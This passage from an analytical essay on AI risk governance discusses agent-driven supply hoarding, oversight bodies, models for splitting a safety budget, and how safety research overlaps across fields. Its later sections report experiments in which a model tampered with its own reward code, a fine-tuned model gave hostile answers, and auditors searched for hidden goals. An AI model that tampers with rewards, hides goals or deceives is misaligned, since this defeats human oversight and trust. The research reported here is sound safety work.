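More documents describe measures against fraud than against weapons and cyberattacks, so these numbers don't show a general neglect of cumulative harm. Only ten documents, about 1.5% of the total, describe concrete measures against AI that pursues its own goals, which is the usual cause of a decisive failure in Kasirzadeh's account. Hung and colleagues suggest that a risk tends to get more detailed treatment if it fits an established area of regulation, as privacy and system security do. This explains the pattern better than a preference for preventing decisive failures does, since officials have long had departments for fraud but have none for the declining value of human effort.

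A document can also describe concrete measures without obliging anyone to carry them out. The 684 documents include bills that Congress never passed. Some of the others tell agencies to plan for security weaknesses but give no criteria for judging the plan. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other commitments, and concludes that companies' own policies offer the strongest coverage of frontier risks. Those policies are voluntary, and a company can drop a risk from them, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

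The AI model's scores are only a rough guide. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that helped develop the method, says researchers chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the project with CSET, warns that the model tends to overrate documents that use the language of governance. If so, even fewer documents may describe real measures than the table suggests. In the initiative's larger map of about 1,000 documents, interactions between agents, the loss of value of human effort and the concentration of power are also among the least covered risks, but this isn't independent confirmation because the 684 federal documents come from the same collection.

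Proposed safeguards are harder to match to particular harms. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 widely discussed frameworks. Testing and auditing accounted for 127, incident reporting for 30 and the assessment of effects on society for 28. Four of the frameworks, which supplied 71 of the measures, did not link those measures to any risks.

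The number of measures is also a poor guide to the effort behind them. Only nine of the 831 concern model alignment, yet an alignment research organisation, Resolution, received one of Coefficient Giving's largest grants of 2026.

### When agents from different developers interact

AI agents carry out tasks by planning a step, acting through software, observing the result and repeating. As more organisations use them, agents from different organisations increasingly interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts interactions between agents by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, or several may agree on rules for a shared platform. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

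Suppose 100 hospitals each use 1,000 bags of saline a week, and suppliers can make 105,000 bags in total. Each hospital has an agent that orders its supplies, and the agents run on models from several developers. A storm delays some deliveries, so every agent orders 10% extra to be safe. Orders rise to 110,000 bags, which leaves a shortfall of 5,000. The agents detect the late deliveries and increase their orders to 20% above normal, so the shortfall grows to 15,000. Although every agent has done what its owner asked and patients still need only 100,000 bags, some hospitals now have spare stock while others cancel operations.

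If one company ran all the hospitals, its managers could see every order and stop the agents. If the hospitals bought through a shared marketplace, its operator could limit the size of orders under the agreed rules. On the open internet, the problem would be much harder to detect and stop.

**Who would detect it?** Each hospital sees only its own orders, and each supplier sees only its own customers. A developer may be able to monitor its own model, but not agents that run on a competitor's. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which examines the European Union's AI Act, argues that governing interacting agents effectively requires information about the whole ecosystem, which no participant can obtain alone. Health officials would probably learn of the problem when hospitals reported running out.

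**Who could order a change?** A hospital could switch off its agent, but it might then run out of saline while other hospitals' agents kept hoarding it. A developer that made its agents more cautious about hoarding would expose its customers to the same shortage. A health ministry might be able to ration saline, but the agents could then hoard syringes.

The AI Act offers limited help because it assigns duties to companies by role, such as providing a model or a complete AI system. Outside companies often make the tools that agents use, such as software for placing orders, and may have neither role. In those cases, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, the Act relies mainly on contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers.

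The hospitals that ran out and their patients would bear most of the loss. To win compensation, they would usually have to prove that a particular defendant caused the shortage. But removing any one hospital's extra 100 bags from the first week would still have left a shortfall of 4,900, so each defendant could argue that the shortage would have happened anyway. Nobody has much reason to pay for prevention either, since a hospital that funded a monitoring system would also be protecting 99 others that paid nothing.

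People also hoard in a crisis, so a shortage like this could happen without AI. Agents could make it worse by reacting within seconds, and those that share a model may all react the same way. No one knows how often this will happen, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence about failures between agents. Nobody is clearly in charge if a shortage does develop, but the example doesn't show that one is likely.

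### Who could take responsibility?

Critch and Russell want one or more institutions to monitor how computing systems interact across the world, and suggest that companies could report their use of computing power as they already report their use of money. Such monitoring could reveal patterns that no single company can see. It would also give the institutions a great deal of private and commercial information, which thieves or a hostile government might misuse.

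Finance has smaller bodies of this kind. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings the main financial regulators together under the Treasury secretary to look for dangers to the whole system. It can also place a large financial company under stricter supervision. A similar council for AI could compare orders from all 100 hospitals and tell regulators when agents were causing a shortage.

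Such a council would need good data and firm legal powers, and both are hard to get. After the flash crash, American regulators ordered a single database of share trades, which took more than a decade to complete. Companies also resist supervision. In 2016, the insurer MetLife persuaded a federal judge to cancel the council's decision about it.

Shared incident reporting would be cheaper. In American aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. If ten hospitals reported strange orders in the same week, an analyst could spot the pattern without seeing every transaction. The drawbacks include the staff time required and the loss of some penalties that might have deterred carelessness. Reporting also works only when someone recognises an incident. The users of Critch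 and Russell's email assistant would have nothing to report, because each of them would just feel a little more nervous.

Governments could also name one minister or department to lead on each harm. This costs little and gives everyone someone to contact, but a lead without power over other departments may achieve little. Britain used lead departments to prepare for emergencies, with the health department responsible for pandemics. In July 2024 the country's COVID-19 inquiry recommended abolishing this arrangement for emergencies that affect the whole of society and putting the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, in charge. Job losses from AI would involve education, tax and welfare as well as employment, so a labour ministry acting alone could face the same difficulty.

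Kasirzadeh proposes combining central oversight with dispersed monitoring. Central oversight would include international monitoring of AI development and emergency plans for decisive failures. The bodies that monitor different sectors would share data about emerging patterns. Existing regulators could do much of this sector monitoring, which would save money and use their knowledge of their sectors.

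Kasirzadeh wants the monitors to detect when accumulated disruption approaches a critical threshold, but leaves open how to set the threshold and which warning signs to use. She also directs central oversight mainly at advanced AI development, so it is unclear who could order hospitals or developers to change their agents after the monitors find a problem. Governments could begin with harms they already measure, such as fraud losses and medicine shortages, and decide in advance who must act when a figure passes an agreed level.

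### Do existing regulators need new powers or more staff?

Critics of new institutions can reply that sector regulators and courts are already responsible for addressing many of these harms. An employer that discriminates through software, for example, can break the same laws as one that discriminates in an interview. Hiring investigators and engineers for existing agencies may therefore be faster than creating a council, and less likely to leave two agencies arguing over the same case.

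The federal documents are consistent with this reply. Hung and colleagues found that coverage and expert-rated vulnerability differed most in finance and healthcare. For example, only 20% of the documents that covered fraud mentioned the finance sector. But their collection mostly excludes general laws, and a banking regulator can investigate fraud without a document about AI. Hung and colleagues also note that both sectors are already heavily regulated.

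Courts can also adapt when victims cannot prove who caused a harm. In 1980 California's Supreme Court considered the claims of women who said that DES, a drug their mothers took during pregnancy, had given them cancer. They could not identify which company had made the pills, so the court allowed them to seek damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. A court might divide the cost of the saline shortage among agent developers in a similar way. But compensation would come after the operations had been cancelled, and the hospitals would still need to show that the developers had done something legally wrong.

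More staff would help most where an agency already has a duty and the authority to act, as with fraud, unfair hiring and unsafe medical devices. They would help much less with job losses or a gradual loss of human influence, because a company can often replace its workers with AI without breaking any law. Experts surveyed by Saeri, Graham and colleagues thought that inequality and unemployment had an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective steps against AI risks. This figure is an opinion, not a measured frequency, and the survey's examples of catastrophe included financial losses of just over $100 billion. But if the experts are even roughly right, governments need to decide who is responsible for these lawful harms as well as hire more people to enforce existing rules.

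## What does a simple model say about splitting a fixed budget?

A government or charity that takes on an unowned harm usually has to use money it could have spent on preventing a decisive failure. A simple model shows what the best split depends on, but it can't be used to calculate that split because nobody has reliable figures for how much risk each extra dollar removes.

### Two separate catastrophes

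Suppose that AI could ruin the world by two routes. Let d(x) be the chance of a decisive catastrophe after spending x on preventing it, and a(y) the chance that cumulative harm ends in catastrophe after spending y on limiting it. Everyday losses that never become catastrophic don't count for now. If the routes are independent, meaning that neither affects the chance of the other, the chance of avoiding both is

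S = (1 − d)(1 − a).

The budget B is fixed, so x + y = B. Let d′ and a′ be the rates at which the two risks change as spending on them rises. Both are negative, because money lowers risk. One more unit spent on decisive risk raises S by −d′(1 − a), and one more unit spent on cumulative risk raises it by −a′(1 − d). If one of these gains is larger, the funder should move money towards it. If both kinds of work receive money at the best split, the gains must be equal, which gives the rule

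−d′/(1 − d) = −a′/(1 − a).

When both risks are small, this means roughly that the last dollar should remove the same amount of risk on either side.

The factor (1 − a) appears because preventing a decisive catastrophe does lasting good only if cumulative harm doesn't ruin the world anyway. Lowering one risk therefore makes work on the other more valuable. The cross-derivative of S, which measures how spending on one side changes the value of spending on the other, is d′a′. Both d′ and a′ are negative, so their product is positive and the two kinds of work are complements.

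The effect is weak unless the risks are large. Cutting d from 10% to 5% raises (1 − d) from 0.90 to 0.95, which increases the value of work on cumulative risk by less than 6%. For someone who thinks d is 80%, halving it would triple the value of that work.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that d starts at 10% and a at 5%, and that each halves with every 50 units spent on reducing it. If the funder spends nothing, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.5%.

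A unit of money removes the same proportion of either risk, so it removes more from the larger one. The funder should therefore spend only on decisive risk until the two are equal, which takes 50 units and brings d down to 5%, and then split any further money equally between them. With 100 units, the best split is 75 for decisive risk and 25 for cumulative risk, which leaves each at 3.54% and the total at 6.95%.

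| Budget | Best split (decisive / cumulative) | Total risk at best split | Total risk at even split | Total risk if all goes to decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 / 0 | 9.75% | 10.36% | 9.75% |
| 100 | 75 / 25 | 6.95% | 7.38% | 7.38% |
| 200 | 125 / 75 | 3.50% | 3.72% | 5.59% |

When money is scarce, it can make sense to spend the whole budget on the larger risk, but not when money is plentiful. In the model, the best share for decisive risk falls from 100% to 75% and then to 62.5% as the budget grows. Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing quickly, so a split that made sense when there was less money may no longer make sense.

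The model takes the size of the budget as given. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much society should pay in total to avoid existential risk from AI. It finds that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption each year, even with the low probabilities of doom that the AI researcher Yann LeCun favours. This result also depends on assumed probabilities, but a budget close to that size would make it much harder to defend spending nothing on one of the routes.

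A moderate error in the split raises total risk only slightly in this example. With 100 units, spending anywhere from half to all of the budget on preventing decisive failures leaves total risk at most 0.43 percentage points above the minimum. That difference matters when the outcome is a catastrophe, but it is small compared with the 7.55 points that the budget removes at the best split. An even split of 109 units would reduce risk as much as the best split of 100, so raising 10% less money would increase risk more than dividing the budget evenly. A gross error is much worse, since spending all 100 units on cumulative risk leaves the total at 11.1%.

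### Two defences against one catastrophe

Model-level and societal safeguards often protect against the same event. Suppose terrorists try to make a pandemic virus with the help of AI. Let p be the chance that the developer's safeguards fail to stop them, and q the chance that disease surveillance and vaccines then fail to contain the outbreak. A catastrophe requires both failures, so the chance of avoiding it is S = 1 − pq.

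The cross-derivative is now −p′q′, which is negative, so the two defences are substitutes. If p is 20% and q is 50%, the risk is 10%, and better containment that lowers q to 40% removes two percentage points. If better model safeguards had already cut p to 10%, the same improvement in containment would remove only one point.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) extends this reasoning to three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and recover. "Resilience" is narrower here than usual because it covers only what happens after a global catastrophe. If c, g and e are the chances that a threat gets past each layer in turn, the chance of extinction is p = c·g·e, where p is now the overall risk.

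Halving any of the three probabilities halves the overall risk. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise funders to compare how many times they can halve each probability, rather than how many percentage points they can remove. If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, the chance of extinction is 1%. Cutting c by ten percentage points reduces that chance to 0.5%, while cutting g by ten points reduces it only to 0.8%.

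They also recommend spreading a large budget over all the layers that have a decent chance of stopping the threat, and leaving out any that don't. For example, once a large asteroid has struck, little could stop the damage from becoming global, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead.

The case for spreading money across layers depends on diminishing returns. If every 50 units spent on a layer halved its chance of failure, 100 units would cut the overall risk to a quarter however the funder divided them. Spreading the money reduces risk more when each further halving in the same layer costs more, as it usually does once someone has taken the cheap measures. So a funder can have good reason to fund both substitutes, but sometimes should not fund both complements, as the 50-unit budget showed.

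For AI, how much each layer of defense helps depends on the threat. An epidemic grows in many steps, which gives health officials several chances to contain it. An AI system that set out to kill everyone might anticipate the survivors' plans and hunt them down, a point Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make about any deliberate attacker. Shelters and food stores would then offer less protection, which is a reason to spend a larger share of that threat's budget on prevention.

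In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker made a related distinction. *Self-protection* lowers the probability of a loss, as a lock does for burglary, and *self-insurance* lowers its size, as a sprinkler does for fire. Average loss is probability times size, so for someone who cares only about the average, the two are substitutes for the same reason that p and q are. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) restates Ehrlich and Becker's result that market insurance, meaning insurance bought from a company, is a substitute for self-insurance but can be a complement to self-protection. For example, if an insurer charges less to customers with better locks, they have a reason to buy both the locks and the insurance.

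Something similar could happen with moderate AI harms if insurers charged hospitals lower premiums for using well-tested agents. Insurance pricing has little bearing on extinction, because no insurer could pay claims afterward.

### How the losses combine

Efforts to prevent two separate losses can also be substitutes. *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks* (Courbage, Loubergé and Peter, 2017) finds this for a person who can spend money to make each loss less likely. One reason is that spending on one kind of prevention leaves less money for everything else. The other is that the losses add up, and a second loss hurts more than the first. A family that has just lost its house to a fire will suffer more from the theft of its car, so preventing the fire makes preventing the theft less urgent.

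The catastrophe model gives the opposite answer because it treats each outcome as total ruin, so once one catastrophe has happened, the other can do no further damage.

A more general formula covers both cases. Let D be the loss from the decisive event alone, A the loss from cumulative harm alone, and L the loss if both happen. For independent risks, the cross-derivative of the expected benefit is d′a′(D + A − L). It is positive if the loss from both is smaller than the two separate losses added together, and negative if it is larger.

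Whether the two kinds of protection are complements or substitutes therefore depends on how severe the cumulative harm is. If the harm is permanent loss of human influence, they are probably complements. If it is widespread fraud and weaker public services, a large cyberattack would probably do more damage in a country that already suffered from them. L would then exceed D + A, and the two kinds of protection would be substitutes, though both could still be well worth funding.

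### When cumulative harm makes a decisive failure more likely

The model's least plausible assumption is that the two kinds of risk are independent. In Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario, years of distrust and economic damage turn a cyberattack into a collapse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors because they weaken the layers of defence without threatening extinction themselves. Their historical example is the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the airport where they collided, and the congestion prevented controllers from keeping taxiing planes off the runway.

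Spending on cumulative harm then also lowers d. Suppose each unit does a fifth as much against decisive risk as a unit spent on that risk directly. In the 100-unit example, the best split moves from 75/25 to about 64/36. If each unit does half as much, the best split is about 34/66, so most of the money goes to cumulative harm even though a catastrophe from cumulative harm is less likely than a decisive one.

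Such a link can also turn the two kinds of work from complements into substitutes. In this example, that happens once the side benefit exceeds about 5% of the direct effect, because work on cumulative harm then removes enough decisive risk to leave noticeably less for direct prevention to reduce. The positive cross-derivative is therefore fragile, since it depends on a degree of separation between the two that few people who worry about cumulative harm would accept.

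Nobody has measured the side benefit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether funders do more good by reducing particular risks or the underlying factors.

### Unequal costs and all-or-nothing problems

One risk may also take fewer units to reduce than the other. If decisive risk still halves for every 50 units but cumulative risk takes a different number to halve, the best split of 100 units changes as follows.

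| Units needed to halve cumulative risk | Best spending on cumulative risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 25 | 33 |
| 5 | 19 |

As progress on a problem gets cheaper, the best split at first gives that problem more money. Once progress is very cheap, a small sum removes most of the risk, and the rest of the budget is more useful elsewhere. A problem being easier is therefore a reason to work on it early, but not always a reason to give it a larger share.

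Work on some problems may bring no benefit until they are completely solved. These are called "clustered value problems" in *Against neglectedness*, an essay on how causes are chosen in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good with limited resources. The essay's examples include eradicating a disease and making AI safe, if any flaw in the system's goals could still lead to disaster.

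Suppose that d stays at 10% until the funder has spent 80 units on it, and then falls to zero. With a budget of 79 units, spending on decisive risk achieves nothing, so all the money should go to cumulative risk, but with a budget of 80 it should all go to decisive risk. With 100 units, an 80/20 split leaves a total risk of 3.8%, and moving five units from decisive to cumulative risk more than triples it, to 13.2%.

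The rule that the last unit of budget should do equal good on both sides cannot give this answer, because it depends on returns falling smoothly. Peter (2025) points out in *The Self-Protection Problem* that returns need not fall smoothly even in the simplest model of prevention, which has a single possible loss.

In practice nobody knows where such a threshold lies, so expected risk falls more gradually as funding rises. If the funder thought that any total from 0 to 200 units was equally likely to be enough, each of the 200 units would remove 0.05 percentage points of expected risk. Much model-level work also helps before anyone has a full solution. For example, monitoring that catches half of an AI system's dangerous actions is worth having.

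### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

Few funders draw curves like these. Many effective altruists compare problems with the method in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which multiplies three quantities:

- scale: the good done by solving a given percentage of the problem;
- solvability: the percentage of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve;
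- neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that one extra person or dollar represents.

The product is the good done per extra person or dollar. For decisive risk, that corresponds to −d′(1 − a) in the model.

Suppose decisive risk receives $1 billion a year and cumulative risk receives $100 million. Suppose also that solving decisive risk would do twice as much good as solving cumulative risk, and that doubling the spending on either would solve the same percentage of it. An extra $1 million would increase spending on decisive risk by 0.1%, or on cumulative risk by 1%. The money would therefore do five times as much good if spent on cumulative risk, even though solving that problem would do half as much good.

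The worked example seemed to favour decisive risk, which also had twice the scale there. The results differ mainly because the methods make different assumptions about how returns diminish. The 80,000 Hours method suggests roughly logarithmic returns, in which each doubling of resources solves a similar share of the problem. On that assumption, the best split here is two to one in favour of the larger risk, whatever the size of the budget. If risk instead halves for every 50 units, it can be best to spend all of a small budget on the larger risk.

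*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that solvability usually varies by a factor of only 100 to 1,000 between the problems people analyse. 80,000 Hours' ratings span a factor of 100 million for scale and a million for neglectedness. If that is right, differences in solvability will often matter less than differences in stakes or existing funding. But the argument assumes that returns are logarithmic, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

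*Against neglectedness* objects that the intermediate terms cancel when the three quantities are multiplied, leaving only good done per dollar. This is true but not very damaging, since people often find it easier to estimate three parts separately than to guess the whole. The paper's more serious objection is that the method focuses on the percentage increase in resources, but an extra researcher may achieve more or less than that percentage implies, depending on how fast returns diminish. The method also breaks down for a problem that has received no resources, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms.

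A cause can also be neglected without being a good opportunity. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns alone do not ensure that extra money does more good in the less funded cause. In the worked example, each of the first 50 units does more good against decisive risk, even though cumulative risk has received nothing up to that point.

Early spending can also achieve very little. *A cause can be too neglected* points out that funders must cover set-up costs before a project produces results. A system for reporting AI incidents, for instance, needs staff, a secure database and many participating companies before anyone can spot a pattern. Donny Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off. He cites solar energy, which still supplied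 only about 7% of the world's electricity despite a record $386 billion of investment in renewable energy in the first half of 2025. Those figures show that solar had plenty of room to grow, but not that each extra dollar achieved more than the one before.

Political work may also become more effective as more people join it. *Neglectedness is overrated* uses the abolition of slavery to argue that broad coalitions win major moral victories. Many safeguards against cumulative harm need new laws, so a campaign with few supporters might achieve more by joining a popular cause, such as protecting children online, than by finding an issue nobody else works on.

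Despite these objections, neglectedness is a reasonable clue about where cheap opportunities remain when a funder knows little else. A direct estimate of what the next grant would achieve should count for more.

### Choosing without knowing the curves

Nobody has reliable values for d, a, the cost of lowering either, or the strength of the link between them. A regulator can estimate a new safeguard's effect on fraud by counting cases before and after it, but this method doesn't work for AI catastrophes because we can observe only one course of the century. Expert surveys provide opinions about the starting risks, but much less information about how spending would change them.

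One way to decide anyway is to choose a split that does tolerably well in every plausible case. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how a lab could divide its computing power between safety and capability, uses *minimax regret* to pick a fixed rule in this way. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result possible in hindsight, and minimax regret selects the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

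Suppose a funder with 100 units doesn't know which risk is 10% and which is 5%. A 75/25 split in favour of decisive risk leaves the least total risk if decisive risk is larger. If cumulative risk is larger, that split leaves a total of 8.71%, compared with 6.95% under the best split, a regret of 1.77 percentage points. An even split has a regret of 0.43 points in both cases, so a funder who wants to minimise the maximum regret would choose it.

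In a third scenario, decisive risk starts at 20% and cumulative risk at only 1%. The best choice there is to spend everything on decisive risk, and an even split has a regret of 4.5 points. Adding this scenario to the other two moves the minimax-regret split from even to very close to 75/25 in favor of decisive risk. Two funders who disagree about the risks can therefore both use minimax regret and still disagree about which scenarios to include. The method also gives a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one.

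## Does research on one kind of safeguard help the other?

Research on preventing one kind of harm can also help prevent the other. For example, a method for stopping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice might also help people trying to control a much more capable system, at no extra cost. Other research does nothing about the other kind of harm, and some makes it worse. The budget model leaves out these effects because it treats money spent against one kind of harm as useless against the other, unless cumulative harm itself makes a decisive failure more likely.

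### How much the research overlaps

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, set out to correct the impression that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two databases for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They found another 117 by following up references from 11 influential papers. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or dealt with one narrow application, and kept 383.

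Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, such as systems rewriting their own code or bypassing their reward signals. Only some of the papers in that smallest group discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the usual division between near-term and long-term problems may be too simple. They point to concepts that matter for both, such as corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it) and adversarial robustness (whether it withstands inputs designed to fool it).

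This is good evidence that most peer-reviewed safety research had little to do with extinction. It is much weaker evidence that research on either kind of safeguard helps the other, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by topic and didn't trace who used the results. A paper on blurred images and a paper on superintelligence can both contain the word "robust" even if neither has results that are useful for the other topic. They also excluded papers on narrow applications, which probably removed many studies of cumulative harm, such as work on hiring software. Their search ended on 1 November 2023 and covered few preprints, the unreviewed papers in which much safety research first appears.

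Adversarial robustness is useful both for preventing decisive failures and for limiting cumulative harm. A model that recognises disguised requests can refuse a terrorist who wants help with a virus and a scammer who wants a convincing fake bank letter.

### Did interpretability move from one side to the other?

In her earlier paper on the two types of existential risk, Kasirzadeh claims more specifically that interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, evolved from interpretable models for social risks into mechanistic interpretability for existential ones. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a neural network. She makes the claim in one sentence and offers no evidence for it.

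Some research on one kind of safeguard doesn't help the other. Critics of opaque software in courts and banks often wanted models simple enough for anyone to read, such as a scorecard that adds points for each previous conviction. That approach doesn't work for language models, because nobody knows how to reduce one to a scorecard.

A technique called concept activation vectors, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list among the influential contributions, carries over better. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher takes three steps:

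1. Feed the network pictures with and without stripes, and record its internal activity.
2. Train a simple second classifier to tell the two sets of recordings apart. This gives a direction in the activity that corresponds to stripes.
3. Measure whether moving the activity in that direction makes the network more confident that the picture shows a zebra.

The method tests for bias when doctors replace zebras and gender replaces stripes. Its first two steps, applied to honest and dishonest answers instead of pictures, produce a kind of lie detector for a language model. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, tested detectors like this in 2025.

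The same tools can therefore serve both kinds of safeguard, as Kasirzadeh says, but one field probably didn't get them from the other. By 2016 researchers were training simple classifiers on neural networks' internal activity just to learn how the networks work. Both fields may have borrowed from that basic research.

Negative results from one kind of safety research can also help the other. Another paper on Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's list tested methods meant to highlight the parts of an image a network relied on. Some of them produced almost the same picture after the researchers had scrambled the network's weights. This matters to anyone who hopes to certify a dangerous model by looking inside it, because it shows that a convincing explanation can reveal very little about the model.

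### Everyday flaws and dangerous behaviour

Experiments on how cheating spreads from one task to another give firmer evidence of a benefit. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward by cheating. The early tasks rewarded it for flattering a user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward. In fewer than 1% of trials it rewrote the code, although nobody had trained it to. Training the model to stop the early kinds of cheating made this tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

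Flattery is a typical cause of cumulative harm, while a system secretly changing its own reward is an early sign of lost control. In this study, work on flattery also reduced reward tampering, though in an artificial setting that the researchers had designed to elicit the tampering.

In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code, and it began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. Other teams got similar results by training models on bad medical advice. A developer who removes such advice from the training data to protect patients may therefore also prevent more dangerous behavior, such as hostility toward humans.

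Researchers can share tools even when their findings don't carry over. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is free testing software in which one AI model plays the user in an invented situation and another scores the resulting conversation. A single run can score a model for flattery and encouraging delusions as well as for deception and attempts to gain power. Once someone has built the software to test for one kind of harm, testing for the other takes little extra work.

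Incident records can also help with both kinds of safeguard. In August 2025 Anthropic published a report on misuse of Claude that covered both a criminal who had extorted at least 17 organisations and a chatbot that helped people run romance scams. Investigators looking for ordinary fraud may come across preparations for a much larger attack.

Researchers have used usage data mainly to study cumulative harm, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude conversations. But in February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. These figures are relevant to gradual disempowerment because they show people handing over decisions, and to decisive failures because a person who approves everything in advance can't stop an agent that goes wrong. Nobody has yet shown that researchers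 working on either problem changed a safeguard because of the figures.

### Problems that alignment leaves in place

Better alignment would do little for many of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose against gradual disempowerment. For example, suppose a state collects $400 billion a year by taxing $1.6 trillion of wages at 25%. If AI then replaces 40% of paid work, wages fall to $960 billion and revenue to $240 billion. The state loses $160 billion a year whether the AI systems are perfectly aligned or barely adequate.

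A 25% tax on company profits would recover the whole loss if all $640 billion of the saved wages became profits, but only $80 billion if companies booked half of those profits abroad. Closing that gap takes tax treaties, inspectors and votes in parliament, none of which depends on research into how models behave.

Tracking human influence has similar needs. A statistics office that recorded the share of national income going to wages, or the share of benefit claims decided without human review, would need legal power to collect the data and access to company records. Alignment research could help a little, for example by testing whether an AI adviser steers officials towards its developer's interests, but tax inspectors and statisticians have little to offer alignment researchers.

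Alignment could even bring the problem forward, since companies replace workers more readily with systems they trust.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues more broadly in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* that safety takes money and time. Keeping a person in the loop, for example, means waiting days or weeks for a decision that an AI system could make in milliseconds. As with fraud prevention, a company pays for its precautions against human extinction while nearly all the benefit goes to other people, so it spends too little on them, and alignment doesn't change that.

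Krueger's example is a system that would earn its developer $1 billion but has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people, that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, close to the value American regulators use, the expected loss is $80 billion, without counting future generations. The developer's own one in a million chance of dying is an expected loss of only $10 on the same scale, so a developer who thinks only of himself will release the system.

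He says that if systems like that exist, "we're probably all going to die very quickly". That overstates the risk unless there are a great many of them. If the risks are independent, it would take about 693,000 such systems to bring the chance of extinction to 50%. The example works better as an illustration of the incentive than as a forecast.

Krueger also describes a "ditch of danger", in which progress in alignment can increase the danger before it reduces it. Companies have little reason to release a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful, but a partly aligned one is useful enough to make money while still not being trustworthy.

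Research can still weaken the bad incentive by making safety cheaper. In the earlier example, the fraud safeguard brings in $5 million of business, so the company would profit from it if research cut its cost from $20 million to $4 million. Krueger objects to the common term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a company can pay once and be safe, when much of the cost comes from finding out whether a system is safe. That is a good reason to expect the cost to fall slowly, but it may still fall far enough to change what companies do.

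He wants more technical research that supports governance, and thinks the safety community has ignored the expertise of AI ethics researchers, who study topics such as fairness and accountability. If he is right, safety research could benefit from this expertise, but few people have tried to use it that way.

### When AI obeys its owners

Alignment can mean that a system does what its developer wants or what its user wants. Krueger thinks alignment to the developer leads to an extreme concentration of power, which he illustrates by imagining Sam Altman waking up a million times smarter. Alignment to the user may lead to something like anarchy, though he allows that society might adapt if the change came smoothly.

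Research that makes AI follow its owner's instructions more reliably could prevent one decisive failure, an AI system escaping human control, but it could also make it easier for a few people to take control from everyone else. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader whose soldiers, police and officials were reliably obedient AI systems would not face that kind of refusal. He would also not need to keep the population content, an argument Kulveit and colleagues make about governments that no longer depend on human labour.

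This argument concerns a technology nobody has used in this way yet. It also doesn't justify preferring unreliable AI, which might ignore a dictator's orders but might just as well ignore everyone's. The risk depends on whose instructions a system accepts and which ones it refuses. A developer could train its models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, but outsiders would need some way to check that the developer hadn't made the models secretly loyal to itself.

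Alignment research may help with that check. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, four teams examined a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three identified the goal. The fourth, which could talk to the model but couldn't study its internal workings or training data, did not. An auditor who can use only a company's public product might fail in the same way.

### Keeping tools from attackers and defenders

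More immediately, secrecy can hinder defenders. A developer can make a cyberattack less likely by training its models to refuse to find software vulnerabilities, or by not releasing its best hacking model. But the people who defend hospitals and power grids also need to find vulnerabilities, and to do so before attackers do. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, cites a Google estimate that attackers begin to exploit newly disclosed vulnerabilities an average of seven days before a patch exists (*AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*).

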